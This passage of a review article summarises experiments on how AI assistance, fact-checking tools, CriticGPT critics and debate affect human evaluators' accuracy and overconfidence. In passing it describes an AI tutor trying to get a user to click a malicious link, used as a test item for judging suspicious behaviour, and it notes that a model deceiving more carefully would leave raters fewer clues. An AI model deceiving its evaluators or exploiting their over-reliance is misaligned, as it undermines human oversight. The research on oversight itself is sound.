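Ten more people researched the same 48 questions without seeing anything from GPT-4. They got 73% right on average, about the same as the people who had read its answers. Recchia and colleagues recruited this group outside the randomized experiment and treat its results as exploratory. Because the group was small and its scores varied widely, the true average could plausibly be from about 64% to 82%.

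The spread of scores may be more informative than the average. Two of the ten got 90% and 88% right, more than any of the 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers. Two others got only 50% and 58%. The standard deviation was 12 percentage points, compared with 4 points (about two questions out of 48) in the control group. If everyone in the control group had copied GPT-4, they would have scored 75%, and most of them landed close to that. GPT-4's answers may have lifted the weaker researchers while holding back the stronger ones, though a group of ten is too small to establish this. The paper gives no confidence figures for the ten, so it doesn't show whether people who research a question without an AI answer have a better sense of when they are wrong.

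## Fact-checking tools, critics and debates built to help raters

Most of the assistants described so far were ordinary chatbots, which give an answer and defend it. A company that pays people to check its model's output can choose what its assistant shows them, such as web sources without a verdict, a list of possible mistakes, or arguments for both sides. Researchers have tried all of these, but they mostly measured accuracy and over-reliance. Only one of the four main experiments below compared how confident people felt with different kinds of help.

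### Explanations that convince when they are wrong

That experiment was also the earliest. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 people to each judge 20 claims as true or false. The claims came from a data set whose writers used Wikipedia to write statements meant to fool other people. One true claim was that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons.

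The researchers gave each of five groups different help. ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) wrote the explanations from ten Wikipedia passages, and its verdicts were right on 78% of the claims.

| Help shown | Accuracy when ChatGPT's verdict was right | When it was wrong | Minutes per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 49% | – |
| Ten Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% | 2.5 |
| ChatGPT's verdict and explanation | 87% | 35% | 1.0 |
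| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% | 2.7 |
| One explanation for each side | 73% | 56% | – |

Overall, people scored 59% unaided, 73% with the passages and 74% with the explanation, which took less than half as long as the passages. But when the explanation was wrong, people did worse than those who had no help. They spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones, so they don't seem to have noticed which ones needed more attention.

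When people did resist a wrong explanation, the most common reason was that it contradicted itself. One claim said that the American judge Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York. ChatGPT called this false, but then gave a place of death in Massachusetts and a cemetery in New York. People would not have that clue if a model deceived them more carefully or simply wrote better.

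Adding the passages to the explanation didn't reliably help, partly because the explanation was more likely to be wrong when the passages lacked necessary evidence. The passages contained all the necessary evidence for about four fifths of the claims. On the rest, ChatGPT's accuracy fell from 80% to 68%, and people's accuracy fell too.

After each claim, participants also rated their confidence from 1 to 5, a scale that can't give an overconfidence gap in percentage points. People without help gave low ratings. With help, people's average rating was more than 60% of the way up the scale even when their answer was wrong. They felt surer with the Wikipedia passages than with ChatGPT's explanation alone, whether they were right or wrong, even though the explanation misled people most often. A designer who wants to reduce over-reliance would choose the passages, while one who wants people to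 feel less sure of their mistakes might choose the explanation.

### Sending the hard sentences to people

Two years later, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a tool on the kind of material that paid raters check. Their paper, *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), used 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot had given to users. Three trained fact-checkers judged each sentence, and their majority verdict served as the right answer.

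The team then trained a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro to check facts by splitting a sentence into separate claims, searching the web, picking out quotes, reasoning about each claim and giving a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence, discarded badly formatted results, and used the most common verdict. The share of the remaining runs that agreed with that verdict served as the AI's confidence, which could range from 50% to 100%.

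The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences. Online recruits working without it were right 75.1% of the time, or 80.6% when the researchers took a majority vote for each sentence. But the AI's advantage disappeared where it was unsure. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, its accuracy was 60.5% and the recruits' majority vote was right 71.3% of the time. If people judge those sentences and the AI judges the rest, accuracy becomes

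$$87.7 + \frac{280}{1918}\,(71.3 - 60.5) \approx 89.3\%$$

When the researchers also showed people the search results and quotes that the AI had found, the accuracy of the majority vote on the 280 sentences rose to 84.5%, which raised overall accuracy to 91.3%. They chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences they report results for, which probably inflates both figures slightly.

### What the AI should show and what it should hide

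To find the best kind of help, the researchers compared ten groups of about 72 people. One group worked unaided and the others saw different parts of the AI's output. The table gives the average accuracy of individual raters on the 280 uncertain sentences. Figures marked "about" were calculated from the published averages and regression results.

| Help shown | Overall | When the AI's verdict was right | When it was wrong |
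|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | about 71% | about 65% |
| Search results and quotes | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Verdict and confidence score | about 68% | about 78% | about 53% |
| Search results, quotes, reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |
| All of these and the confidence score | about 69% | 84% | about 46% |
| Two full cases for opposite verdicts | 64.9% | about 69% | about 58% |

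Showing raters the AI's reasoning and verdict together raised their accuracy by about 15 points when the AI was right and lowered it by about as much when the AI was wrong. Raters over-relied on this information despite several on-screen warnings that it could mislead them and instructions in the tutorial to be critical of it. Showing only the verdict did less harm, and the drop in accuracy when the verdict was wrong could be due to chance.

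Quotes without a verdict helped when the AI was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. A rater who sees only quotes still has to decide what they imply. A wrong verdict may also come from bad reasoning about good sources, in which case the quotes alone are still useful. Quotes without a verdict were the only kind of help that significantly raised overall accuracy (p = 0.023). But this was one of nine comparisons with the unaided group, and a standard correction would require a p-value below about 0.006. The similar result for Wikipedia passages in Si and colleagues' experiment makes the finding more believable.

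Whether hiding the verdict is worthwhile depends on how often the AI is right. If it is right on a share $p$ of the sentences, and raters behave as they did here, the full explanation and the quotes give equal accuracy when

$$86p + 45(1-p) = 79.3p + 64(1-p)$$

which gives $p \approx 0.74$. The same calculation with Si and colleagues' figures gives about 0.70. On the uncertain sentences the AI was right only 60.5% of the time, so the quotes won. An assistant that is right 95% of the time would make the full explanation look better, by about five percentage points. Raters would then misjudge 55% of the sentences that the AI got wrong, compared with 36% if they had seen only the quotes. As assistants improve, then, a company that picks its tools by average accuracy will tend to pick the ones that make the remaining errors hardest to catch.

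Offering raters a bonus equal to an hour's pay for getting at least 80% right didn't solve the problem. On sentences that the AI misjudged, the bonus raised unaided raters' accuracy from about 61% to 67%, but raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict still got only about 40% right.

The experiment measured only over-reliance. Raters stated their confidence in each judgement on a four-point scale from "not at all confident" to "completely confident", but the researchers left those ratings out of their analysis.

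### The benefit faded with practice

Later the team repeated the test with the same pool of recruits, who had done more fact-checking since. Their unaided accuracy had risen from 75.1% to 82.7% on all sentences, and from 67.3% to 74.1% on the uncertain ones. Quotes no longer made a significant difference. The full output, with the verdict and the confidence score, now lowered accuracy on the uncertain sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%.

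The results suggest that a hint with 60% accuracy helps a novice whose own guesses are not much better, but that once she is right 74% of the time, the same hint is more likely to make her abandon a correct answer. However, the experiment didn't assign anyone to practise. People could also take part in several of the later tests, and some had gained experience on other teams' fact-checking projects.

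Much of the apparent gain from quotes in the 91.3% figure may also have come from raters getting better with practice. The researchers had opened the test with quotes to everyone who had taken part before, and compared it with a much earlier unaided test. In the final round, when all the groups had similar experience, sending the uncertain sentences to people gave 90.3% accuracy without help and 90.5% with quotes.

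### The AI's two best answers

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), another project led by Jain, tested showing people two verdicts to keep them from fixing on one. It used a newer model, GPT-5-mini, and a wider range of questions. The 1,886 items included web research, long stories, graduate-level science and transcripts in which people had to decide whether an AI assistant was behaving suspiciously.

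Participants in the aided groups worked on questions where GPT-5-mini was least confident. One group saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. Another group saw each question split into smaller ones and answered those the model was unsure about. The model then put together a final answer. The table gives accuracy on the 122 questions in the final test.

| Help | GPT-5-mini right (46 questions) | GPT-5-mini wrong (76 questions) |
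|---|---|---|
| None | 43.5% | 19.3% |
| Two most likely answers | 60.9% | 24.6% |
| Smaller questions | 35.8% | 20.5% |

Seeing two answers raised accuracy by 17.4 points when the model's final answer was right. When it was wrong, accuracy rose by 5.3 points, which could be due to chance (the 95% interval runs from −2.2 to 12.7). Xu and colleagues call this pattern overreliance. When the model was wrong, people adopted one of the suggestions 61% of the time and were then right only 22% of the time.

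The evidence for over-reliance is weaker here than in the earlier experiments, because people with wrong advice did no worse than people without it. Even those who adopted a suggestion when the model was wrong did slightly better than the unaided group's 19.3%, presumably because the model's second answer was sometimes correct. The two gains may not differ, since a rough calculation from the published intervals puts the difference at 12 points, give or take 14. The "unaided" participants could also search the web and use other AI tools as long as they didn't rely on AI alone, so the comparison isn't strictly between people with and without AI.

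The two suggested answers helped most when people could check them quickly. On questions about long stories, readers knew from a suggested answer what to look for and could then find the passage. Ten of the 24 questions people got right because they adopted a good suggestion were about stories. Bad suggestions led people away from the right answer on 15 questions, 8 of which needed web research, where checking takes longer. People also tended to stick with the first suggestion and discount the second, even when the second was correct.

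Splitting a question into smaller ones could leave out the original question. In one transcript, an AI tutor tried to get a user to click a malicious link while talking about gardening. The evaluator only had to decide whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously, but GPT-5-mini produced ten questions about weeds, groundcover and keeping cats away, and none about the tutor's behaviour. With this kind of help, the majority answer was wrong on all 17 suspicious-behaviour transcripts in the final test.

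The experiment also shows a weakness in sending only uncertain cases to people. That method works if the AI is less confident when it is wrong. On the suspicious-behaviour transcripts, GPT-5-mini's confidence was no better than chance at predicting whether its answer was right (ROC area of about 0.5). Across all 952 questions in the main test, people got 85 right that the model got wrong, but the routing sent only 9 of these to people. Overall accuracy rose from 68.9% to 69.3%.

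Participants rated their confidence in every answer from 0 to 100. Before the researchers adjusted these ratings, unaided people's confidence had a Brier score of 0.253 for the majority answers, slightly worse than if they had said 50% every time. The researchers used the ratings only to decide whose answer to accept, and didn't report whether people felt more confident with the AI's suggestions.

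### Critics that look for bugs

A *critic* is a model that points out possible mistakes but, unlike a fact-checking tool that gives a verdict, leaves the conclusion to the evaluator. OpenAI trained one for code, called CriticGPT, which McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) describe in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. It reads a question and a model's answer, quotes lines from the answer and comments on what is wrong with them. One of the paper's examples uses a task from Perry and colleagues' experiment on code security, which was to write code that opens files only inside one directory. ChatGPT's code checked whether a path began with the permitted directory's name. CriticGPT pointed out that an attacker could get around this check with symbolic links or a similarly named directory.

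To train CriticGPT, the researchers paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and to describe them. The contractors tested each bug against an existing critic, which had to miss it at least once in three attempts. They then rated several critiques of the altered code, and the researchers trained CriticGPT to write the kind that got high ratings. Because the bugs were planted, the raters knew what a good critique should mention.

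CriticGPT caught substantially more of the planted bugs than contractors who reviewed the same code. The contractors typically had five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each program. For mistakes ChatGPT had made on its own, raters preferred CriticGPT's comments to a person's 63% of the time. McAleese and colleagues think people did worse mainly because they wrote fewer comments, and also because they didn't know some of the libraries.

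Some contractors received CriticGPT's comments as a draft of their own review. They often kept comments unchanged or deleted them, but added new ones less often. Working this way, they caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT did alone and reported fewer invented ones. They also covered the serious problems more fully than contractors working without help. They therefore seem to have helped mostly by removing false alarms, and a reviewer who rarely adds comments won't find many of the bugs that the critic missed.

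Just as a fact-checking tool can give a wrong verdict, CriticGPT can report bugs that don't exist. McAleese and colleagues warn that these invented bugs could lead people into mistakes they would otherwise have avoided. When the researchers made the critic write longer reviews, it caught more real bugs but also invented more and made more trivial complaints.

A reviewer's confidence after reading such a critique should depend on whether it reports a bug. In an invented example, 10 of 100 programs have a serious bug. The critic reports a serious bug in 8 of those 10 and in 18 of the 90 sound programs. Only 8 of its 26 reports are correct, so a reviewer should be about 31% sure that a flagged program has a serious bug. Of the 74 programs it doesn't flag, 72 are sound, so she should be about 97% sure of those. If she finds every comment convincing, she will be far too confident when she rejects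 a program, though her confidence when she approves one will be justified.

The main tests used only code with known bugs, so they can't show how often the critic would lead people to reject sound code. Raters scored each critique from 1 to 7 on whether it caught the known bug, covered the serious problems, contained invented or trivial ones, and was helpful overall. These scores don't measure how confident reviewers were in the code.

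CriticGPT found hundreds of errors in answers that people had rated "flawless" while preparing ChatGPT's training data, which suggests that people were too confident without a critic. Most of those answers weren't code, although the critic had been trained to review code.

### Debate and consultancy

In a *debate*, two advisers argue for opposite answers and a judge decides between them. The advisers can be people or AI models. Researchers compare debate with *consultancy*, where a single adviser argues for one answer, which may be wrong, and the judge decides whether to believe it. Consultancy resembles asking a chatbot to defend what it has just said.

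Adding an opponent could raise a judge's confidence without improving her accuracy, even though the opponent is meant to make her more accurate by exposing false arguments. Suppose an adviser can make a persuasive case for a right answer 90% of the time and for a wrong answer 70% of the time. The judge knows nothing about the subject. She accepts a case if she finds it persuasive and rejects it otherwise, feeling 85% sure either way.

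In consultancy, the adviser defends the right answer half the time. The judge's accuracy is

$$0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.3 = 60\%$$

and her confidence is 85%, so she is overconfident by 25 points.

In a debate, she hears both cases. Only the right one persuades her 27% of the time (0.9 × 0.3), and only the wrong one does 7% of the time (0.1 × 0.7). In the remaining 66% of debates the two cases seem equally good or equally bad, so she guesses and says 50%. Her accuracy is

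$$0.27 + 0.66 \times 0.5 = 60\%$$

exactly as before. Her average confidence is now

$$0.34 \times 85 + 0.66 \times 50 \approx 62\%$$

so she is overconfident by only about 2 points. Hearing a good case for the other side has shown her that a good case doesn't prove much. The example is generous to debate, because it assumes that the judge recognises a tie and that the right answer is easier to defend. If false answers were easier to defend, she would be wrong more often than right, and would still feel 85% sure whenever one side alone persuaded her.

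Experiments on debate have mostly asked whether it makes judges more accurate. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael et al., 2023) and *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) both reported that it can. McAleese and colleagues point out that such work relied mainly on questions about short science-fiction stories the judges had not read. Jain and colleagues conclude from these and related experiments that debate helps when the advisers know something the judge doesn't. Without that difference, judges gain little, and further rounds of argument don't add to the benefit. In two experiments in 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that neither one round nor two helped people answer hard reading questions.

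One would expect a difference in knowledge when people oversee a more capable model, so the favourable results come from the more relevant setting. But better accuracy doesn't show that judges know when they might be wrong.

Two of the experiments already described included a simple debate, with one written case for each side and no chance to reply. In Si and colleagues' version, seeing both cases raised accuracy from 35% to 56% on the claims where ChatGPT's single explanation was wrong, but lowered it from 87% to 73% where that explanation was right. People most often said they had chosen the case that sounded stronger. In about a quarter of the responses, they said both cases supported the same answer, because ChatGPT had failed to argue its assigned side. People would not have that clue if the model could argue any side well.

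An opposing argument can fail to help a judge even when it is correct. ChatGPT argued both for and against the false claim that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in history for wins as a manager. Its case for the claim repeated that he was third, and its case against correctly said that he was fifth. A judge who doesn't follow baseball and can't look it up has no way to choose between the two. She can tell from the contradiction that one side is wrong, which should at least make her less sure. Participants reported less confidence with the two cases than with Wikipedia passages, but so did people who had read a single explanation. It therefore isn't clear that the opposing case was the reason for their lower confidence.

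The debate gave raters at Google DeepMind quotes from real web pages on both sides, but they did only about as well as unaided raters, whether the AI's usual verdict was right or wrong. Jain and colleagues note that the debate contained twice as much text as the next longest kind of help, and that they hadn't trained the model to argue both sides. Raters may have ignored it. The task was also harder because the study used sentences on which no more than 62% of the AI's runs had agreed on a verdict, so neither side may have had much better evidence to offer.

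Raters who avoid over-reliance by ignoring the assistant are no better off than they would be without one. The two-sided arguments in Recchia and colleagues' first study did at least make people more cautious about the model's answer. To show that debate keeps confidence in line with accuracy, an experiment would have to find that judges become less sure mainly when they are wrong. Jain and colleagues' unused confidence ratings could provide a first test, because they cover raters who saw one case, two cases or none.

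## Why help raises confidence more than accuracy

People usually can't tell directly whether an answer is right, so they rely on cues such as how complete it looks, how sure the adviser sounds and whether anything contradicts it. An AI assistant changes many of these cues at once, and when this doesn't make the person's final answer more likely to be right, their confidence rises more than their accuracy.

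The experiments suggest six ways that help could raise confidence more than accuracy, and several probably operate together in an ordinary chat. None of them necessarily widens the gap between the two. In Fernandes and colleagues' LSAT experiment, ChatGPT raised people's scores about as much as it raised their estimates of those scores.

### Long and fluent explanations

A language model can write a clear defence of a wrong answer about as easily as of a right one. A reader may take the clarity and the number of reasons given as signs that the answer is correct, so her confidence can rise on wrong answers as well as right ones.

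Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of explanation length directly in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. They showed 179 people language models' answers to exam or trivia questions, with explanations, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. The models had written nine versions of each explanation, combining three lengths with three degrees of certainty. The long versions typically had 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. The shortest had about nine words and gave no reasons, as in "I am sure that the answer is [A]."

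People were most confident in answers with long explanations, less confident in those with short ones, and least confident in those with none. The researchers balanced the versions across questions, so the answers were about equally accurate at every length. The extra text didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones. The area under the ROC curve was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, where 0.5 is chance.

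This is the most relevant experiment on length because the participants were judging a model's answers, as evaluators do. But the longer versions also differed in content. In the paper's physics example, two of the long versions repeat their conclusion at the end, and the short, uncertain version names a different option as correct. Readers may have responded to the number of reasons or the repetition rather than to length.

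*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) reports another experiment, in which 28 people predicted how GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions, first without the model's explanations and then with them. With the explanations, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, while their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. Practice from the first set of predictions may account for some of the added confidence.

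AI text is usually both easy to read and long, but the fact-checking experiment by Si and colleagues separated the two. People took more than twice as long to get through ten Wikipedia passages as ChatGPT's explanation, yet the passages left them more confident. If ease of reading were the main cause of confidence, the explanation should have raised it more. Length fits that result better, and so does the reassurance of seeing real sources.

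### The AI's stated certainty

When an assistant says "I am sure" or puts its confidence at 95%, a user who can't judge the question herself may adopt that confidence. If the assistant is overconfident, she will then be overconfident too.

Steyvers and colleagues tested this in the same experiment. People were less confident when the model's answer was worded as "somewhat sure" instead of "sure", and less confident still when it was worded as "not sure", although the answer was the same. In the yes/no experiment by Sun and colleagues, seeing a model's stated confidence as well as its answer also made people more confident than seeing the answer alone, but barely more accurate.

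The AI's certainty might also affect how sure people are of their own judgements. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *As Confidence Aligns*, had 270 people predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year from eight facts, such as age and occupation. Participants made 40 predictions alone, 40 with an AI and 40 alone again. In the middle stage, they recorded their own prediction and confidence on each case before seeing the AI's. The AI was right 80% of the time, with an average confidence of 80.4%. People's own predictions were right about 64% of the time, with no significant change between stages.

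In the middle stage, people's average confidence moved closer to the AI's, and it stayed closer when they worked alone again. They rated their confidence before seeing the AI's prediction for each case, so that prediction couldn't have affected the rating. In the middle stage, 201 of the 270 people were overconfident but still less confident than the AI, so moving towards its confidence took them further from their own accuracy.

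However, every participant saw an AI with the same average confidence, and most were less confident than it was. Anything that made people surer during the session, such as getting used to the task, would have looked like alignment with the AI. Li and colleagues acknowledge this problem and point out that some people who had been surer than the AI became less sure, but unusually high ratings tend to fall on a second measurement anyway. Settling the question would require randomly assigning people to either a more confident or a less confident AI.

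Inflated confidence doesn't always increase reliance on the AI. In one version of the task, where people could revise their prediction after seeing the AI's, those whose confidence was more poorly calibrated rejected its correct advice more often and followed its wrong advice less often. Li and colleagues suggest these people had become too sure of their own predictions to give them up. If so, an assistant can make people so confident that they ignore its correct advice.

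### Taking the AI's competence for one's own

People who read a good explanation may later believe they already knew what they learned from it. If so, they will overrate their own knowledge as well as the answer, and may feel better able to judge the next question than they are.

Most of the evidence comes from studies of web search. Fisher, Goddu and Keil reported nine experiments on the effect in 2015. They found that people who had searched online for explanations to one set of questions then rated their own knowledge of a second, unrelated set more highly. *People mistake the internet's knowledge for their own* (Ward, 2021) found that people who used Google could believe they had remembered what they had just looked up.

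Part of the effect comes from something other than what people read. In Eliseev and Marsh (2023), *Understanding why searching the internet inflates confidence in explanatory ability*, people who searched for explanations rated their explanatory ability higher than people who read the same explanations without searching. Hamilton and Qi, in *Search Fluency Mistaken for Understanding*, link the effect of searching to how easily a search engine produces an answer, so it may overlap with the effect of fluent text. Confidence may rise even without new information. According to research reviewed in *Too humble for words*, people think they understand natural phenomena better when told that experts understand them.

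A person who rates her knowledge more highly after searching may have learned something rather than become overconfident. Mattes and Pieschl (2022), in *An Alignment of Standards Enhances Metacognitive Judgment Accuracy in Explanatory Knowledge Tasks*, point out that Fisher and his co-authors didn't measure performance. In Mattes and Pieschl's experiment, 166 people wrote answers to questions such as why Swiss cheese has holes, with and without the internet. Independent raters scored the answers. On a scale of about seven points, people overrated their answers by 0.55 points with the internet and 0.25 without.

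That difference is small, and the p-value of 0.035 comes from a one-sided test. A two-sided test would give about 0.07. Mattes and Pieschl also asked people how good their answers were, not how much they themselves knew. Their result therefore shows slightly more overconfidence with the internet, but it does not show that people mistook the internet's knowledge for their own.

Chatbots may not raise people's confidence in their own abilities the way search engines do. *Searching for Information in the Digital Age*, a dissertation reporting nine experiments, concludes that the effect of searching depends on the cues available during the search. One such cue is having someone to talk to. In *Mind or Machine?*, people who used a search engine rated their own cognitive abilities more highly, but people who got information from a conversational digital agent did not. A conversation may make it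 more obvious which knowledge is the person's own and which came from the agent.

Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) report the closest test with a modern language model in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*. In their second study, 300 people each planned four events, such as a camping trip and a dinner party. Everyone planned the first and last alone. For the middle two, about half, chosen at random, received a plan written by GPT-4. Before and after each event, participants rated their confidence in themselves and in the AI from 1 to 7.

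The abstract states that advice increased people's confidence both in the AI and in themselves. The evidence is good for confidence in the AI, but people's average self-confidence was the same with and without advice (p = 0.999). The claim about self-confidence relies on a weaker result (p = 0.042), that advice weakened the link between people's self-confidence before and after planning. People who started out unsure of themselves ended slightly surer than they would have without advice, and those who started out sure ended slightly less sure. For someone who began one standard deviation below average, the estimated gain was about a tenth of a standard deviation.

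Advice also didn't change how confident people felt before planning the last event alone. The LSAT test-takers' estimates of how they would score without AI stayed the same after 20 problems with ChatGPT. So in short sessions with a chatbot, people seem more likely to overrate the AI than themselves.

### Less checking and fewer signs of error

A person working alone often notices when something is wrong because she gets stuck, reaches two different answers or finds a gap in her plan, and this lowers her confidence. If she accepts finished work from an assistant, she skips the steps where she would have run into such problems, and may wrongly conclude that the work has none.

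Colombatto and colleagues tested whether people miss gaps in this way by secretly removing three important steps from the AI's plan for each event. Participants knew that the AI could make mistakes and that the most complete plan would win a $10 bonus. Those who received advice covered 55.5% of the steps in a model answer, compared with 43.5% for those without advice. But they included only 17.9% of the removed steps, compared with 24.7% for those without advice.

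People with advice missed more of the steps the AI had left out of its plan, but this doesn't show how carefully they checked the plan. It also doesn't show that missing those steps made them more confident, since average self-confidence was the same in both groups. The item-by-item ratings in Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiment are more relevant to that question, because people were about as confident after wrong advice as after right advice. We would expect this if they hadn't noticed the errors, but it could also happen if they had checked the advice and been persuaded by it.

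People also tend to check less when they feel confident, as in the studies of coloured displays and medical diagnoses described earlier. *Thinking without knowing* reviews similar findings about consumers. In one, people who thought they knew more were less likely to use a website about buying a home. If both effects are real, a convincing answer would make the user check less, and finding no errors would then make her even more confident.

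Freelancers in a study by Recchia and colleagues grew more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers as they researched them. Their confidence should have fallen if a lack of checking were the main problem.

### Research that confirms the first answer

An AI's answer also affects what people look for next. They may search for its wording, find pages that use the same terms, and count those pages as support. Many of Recchia's freelancers similarly counted the lack of a contradiction as support.

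Help can raise confidence more than accuracy even without AI. *Impact of Web Searching and Social Feedback on Consumer Decision Making* recorded people's answers and confidence before and after they searched the web. In the 108 cases where the answer was wrong both times, people were more confident after the search in 52% and less confident in only 14%.

People were confident in 55% of their wrong answers before the search and 82% after it. Some of that rise may come from a change in which answers were wrong, since searching corrected many of the original errors and those that remained may have been the ones with the most misleading evidence online. Following the same 108 cases before and after the search avoids this problem.

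Searching also raised the share of right answers that people were confident in, from 62% to 95.5%. The gap between that share and the share for wrong answers grew from about 6 points to about 13. People's confidence became somewhat more informative, but they were still confident in four out of five wrong answers.

When people said they didn't know the answer, then searched and got it wrong, they felt confident in their answer 56% of the time. They had no earlier answer to confirm, which suggests that misleading or misunderstood pages can produce confident mistakes without confirmation bias. But this group was small, and the true share could plausibly be from 37% to 72%.

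### Agreement counted as independent evidence

Evaluators often ask an AI assistant whether another model's output is right. The assistant's approval should make an evaluator more confident, but how much more depends on how often the assistant approves wrong outputs. The evaluator can easily underestimate that rate if the assistant tends to make the same mistakes as the evaluated model.

Suppose that 75% of a model's outputs are right and that the assistant approves 95% of the right ones. The evaluator believes that it approves only 20% of the wrong ones. After an approval, she should think the output is right with probability

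$$\frac{0.75 \times 0.95}{0.75 \times 0.95 + 0.25 \times 0.20} \approx 0.93$$

But suppose the assistant shares many of the evaluated model's blind spots and really approves 60% of the wrong outputs. The correct probability is then

$$\frac{0.75 \times 0.95}{0.75 \times 0.95 + 0.25 \times 0.60} \approx 0.83$$

Now suppose she accepts whatever the assistant approves and rejects the rest. Without the assistant, she would have accepted everything and been right 75% of the time, with 75% confidence. The table shows how the assistant changes her accuracy and confidence.

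| | Without the assistant | With the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of her verdicts | 75% | 81% |
| Her average confidence | 75% | 92% |
| Overconfidence gap | 0 points | 11 points |

The assistant does help her, since she now catches 40% of the errors. She also reasons correctly from what she believes. Her only mistake is that she misjudges how often the assistant approves wrong outputs, and because of it her confidence rises by 17 points while her accuracy rises by only 6.

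Asking the assistant again can make the problem worse. If the evaluator gets three approvals and treats them as independent, her confidence will rise to 99.7%. But if the assistant is only repeating its first judgement, the correct figure is still 83%. Bowman and colleagues treated four users of the same model as independent when combining their answers into group verdicts, which were also far too confident.

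Some evidence suggests that language models make correlated errors. A model can repeat its own mistakes even after a reset, as Bowman's did about leadership styles. GPT-4's research guidance also didn't help Recchia's freelancers find GPT-4's errors. Using another company's model may not solve the problem, since GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash both missed the same question out of the six about film that Marcoccia and colleagues used. A single shared mistake is weak evidence, though, because two models that each missed one of six questions would miss the same one by chance one time in six.

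None of these experiments shows how much evaluators allow for shared errors. Researchers could test this by showing people the same approval of an answer and telling some that it came from the model that wrote the answer and others that it came from an unrelated model. If people allow for shared errors, the first group should be less reassured.

### What remains confounded

The effect of the AI's stated certainty is the best established of the six, because experimenters varied it while keeping the answer the same. Steyvers and colleagues also varied length separately from certainty, so longer explanations don't raise confidence only by sounding surer. Each participant saw all nine kinds of explanation, so differences in people's prior trust in AI can't explain these effects.

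Prior trust could still explain much of the overconfidence in other experiments. Participants in the LSAT study thought ChatGPT would score about four points higher than it did. Someone who expects an assistant to be right will feel sure of its answers even without a long explanation or a claim of certainty. As with the film questions, though, the choice of test items can make reasonable trust look excessive. Steyvers and colleagues chose trivia questions that their version of GPT-4o answered correctly 63% of the time, compared with 85% for the larger set they drew from.

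Too much trust in the evaluated model can also look just like a failure to allow for shared errors. Take an evaluator who knows that the assistant approves 60% of wrong outputs, but believes that the evaluated model is right 90% of the time instead of 75%. After an approval, her confidence will be

$$\frac{0.90 \times 0.95}{0.90 \times 0.95 + 0.10 \times 0.60} \approx 0.93$$

The evaluator who was right about the model but wrong about the assistant is equally confident. Asking people how confident they are can't show which mistake they made. Researchers would also have to ask evaluators how often they think each system is wrong.

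In the income experiment, people may have copied the AI's level of confidence, or they may have felt that working with it had made them better at the task. Either would explain why they stayed more confident when they worked alone again. The effects of poor checking and one-sided research are also hard to separate unless experimenters record what people looked at and how they interpreted it.

Ordinary chatbots combine most of these influences. In Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiments, confidence could have risen because of the chatbot's explanation, its assured tone, the work participants skipped, or their trust in the AI. The experiments can't show how much each contributed.

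## What narrows the gap

AI help widened the overconfidence gap on the yes/no questions but narrowed it for individual answers on the LSAT problems. This difference depends partly on how much the help raised accuracy and how overconfident people were without it.

Third, whether people can tell when the advice is bad also affects the gap. Rewards with immediate feedback narrowed the gap in Shaw and Nave's puzzles, and showing raters quotes without a verdict did not measurably harm their judgments when the AI was wrong. Other experiments have tried to give people better information about the AI's reliability or help them judge their own. Most measured accuracy or over-reliance, but few measured people's confidence in their final answers.

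### Confidence scores that follow the AI's errors

If an assistant is less confident when it is wrong, people can use its confidence to decide which answers to doubt. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles. People answered each puzzle alone, then saw a scripted AI's answer labeled high, medium or low confidence, and could revise their own. The AI was right on half the puzzles. The label matched the answer on eight puzzles (high for a right answer, low for a wrong one), was reversed on seven, and was medium on five.

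Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points between people's first and final answers on the puzzles with fitting labels, and by 2 points on those with reversed labels. Reversed labels did harm whether the AI was right or wrong. When the AI was right but its label was low, people who started with a wrong answer were more likely to stay wrong than to correct it. When the AI was wrong but its label was high, people who started with the right answer abandoned it more often than when the label was low, although most still kept it.

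People clearly followed the labels, but the experiment can't show that labels are better than no labels, because everyone saw them. Everyone also saw the two kinds of label on different puzzles in the same order, so some of the difference may come from the puzzles. Fregosi and colleagues asked people how confident they were before and after the advice, but used those ratings only as part of a combined measure of reliance. It therefore isn't known whether fitting labels narrowed the overconfidence gap.

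In a better-controlled test, Li and Steyvers had 110 people watch 100 short animations of coloured dots and judge which of four colours was most common. They randomly assigned each person to one of five simulated assistants. Four of the assistants were equally accurate but differed in how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones.

| AI's accuracy | ROC area of the AI's confidence | People's accuracy before advice | After advice |
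|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% |

When the AI's confidence was uninformative, people did about as well as if they had copied every answer. Someone who always knew when the AI was wrong could copy its right answers and use her own judgement on the rest. At 53% accuracy on her own, she would score

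$$0.66 + 0.34 \times 0.53 \approx 0.84$$

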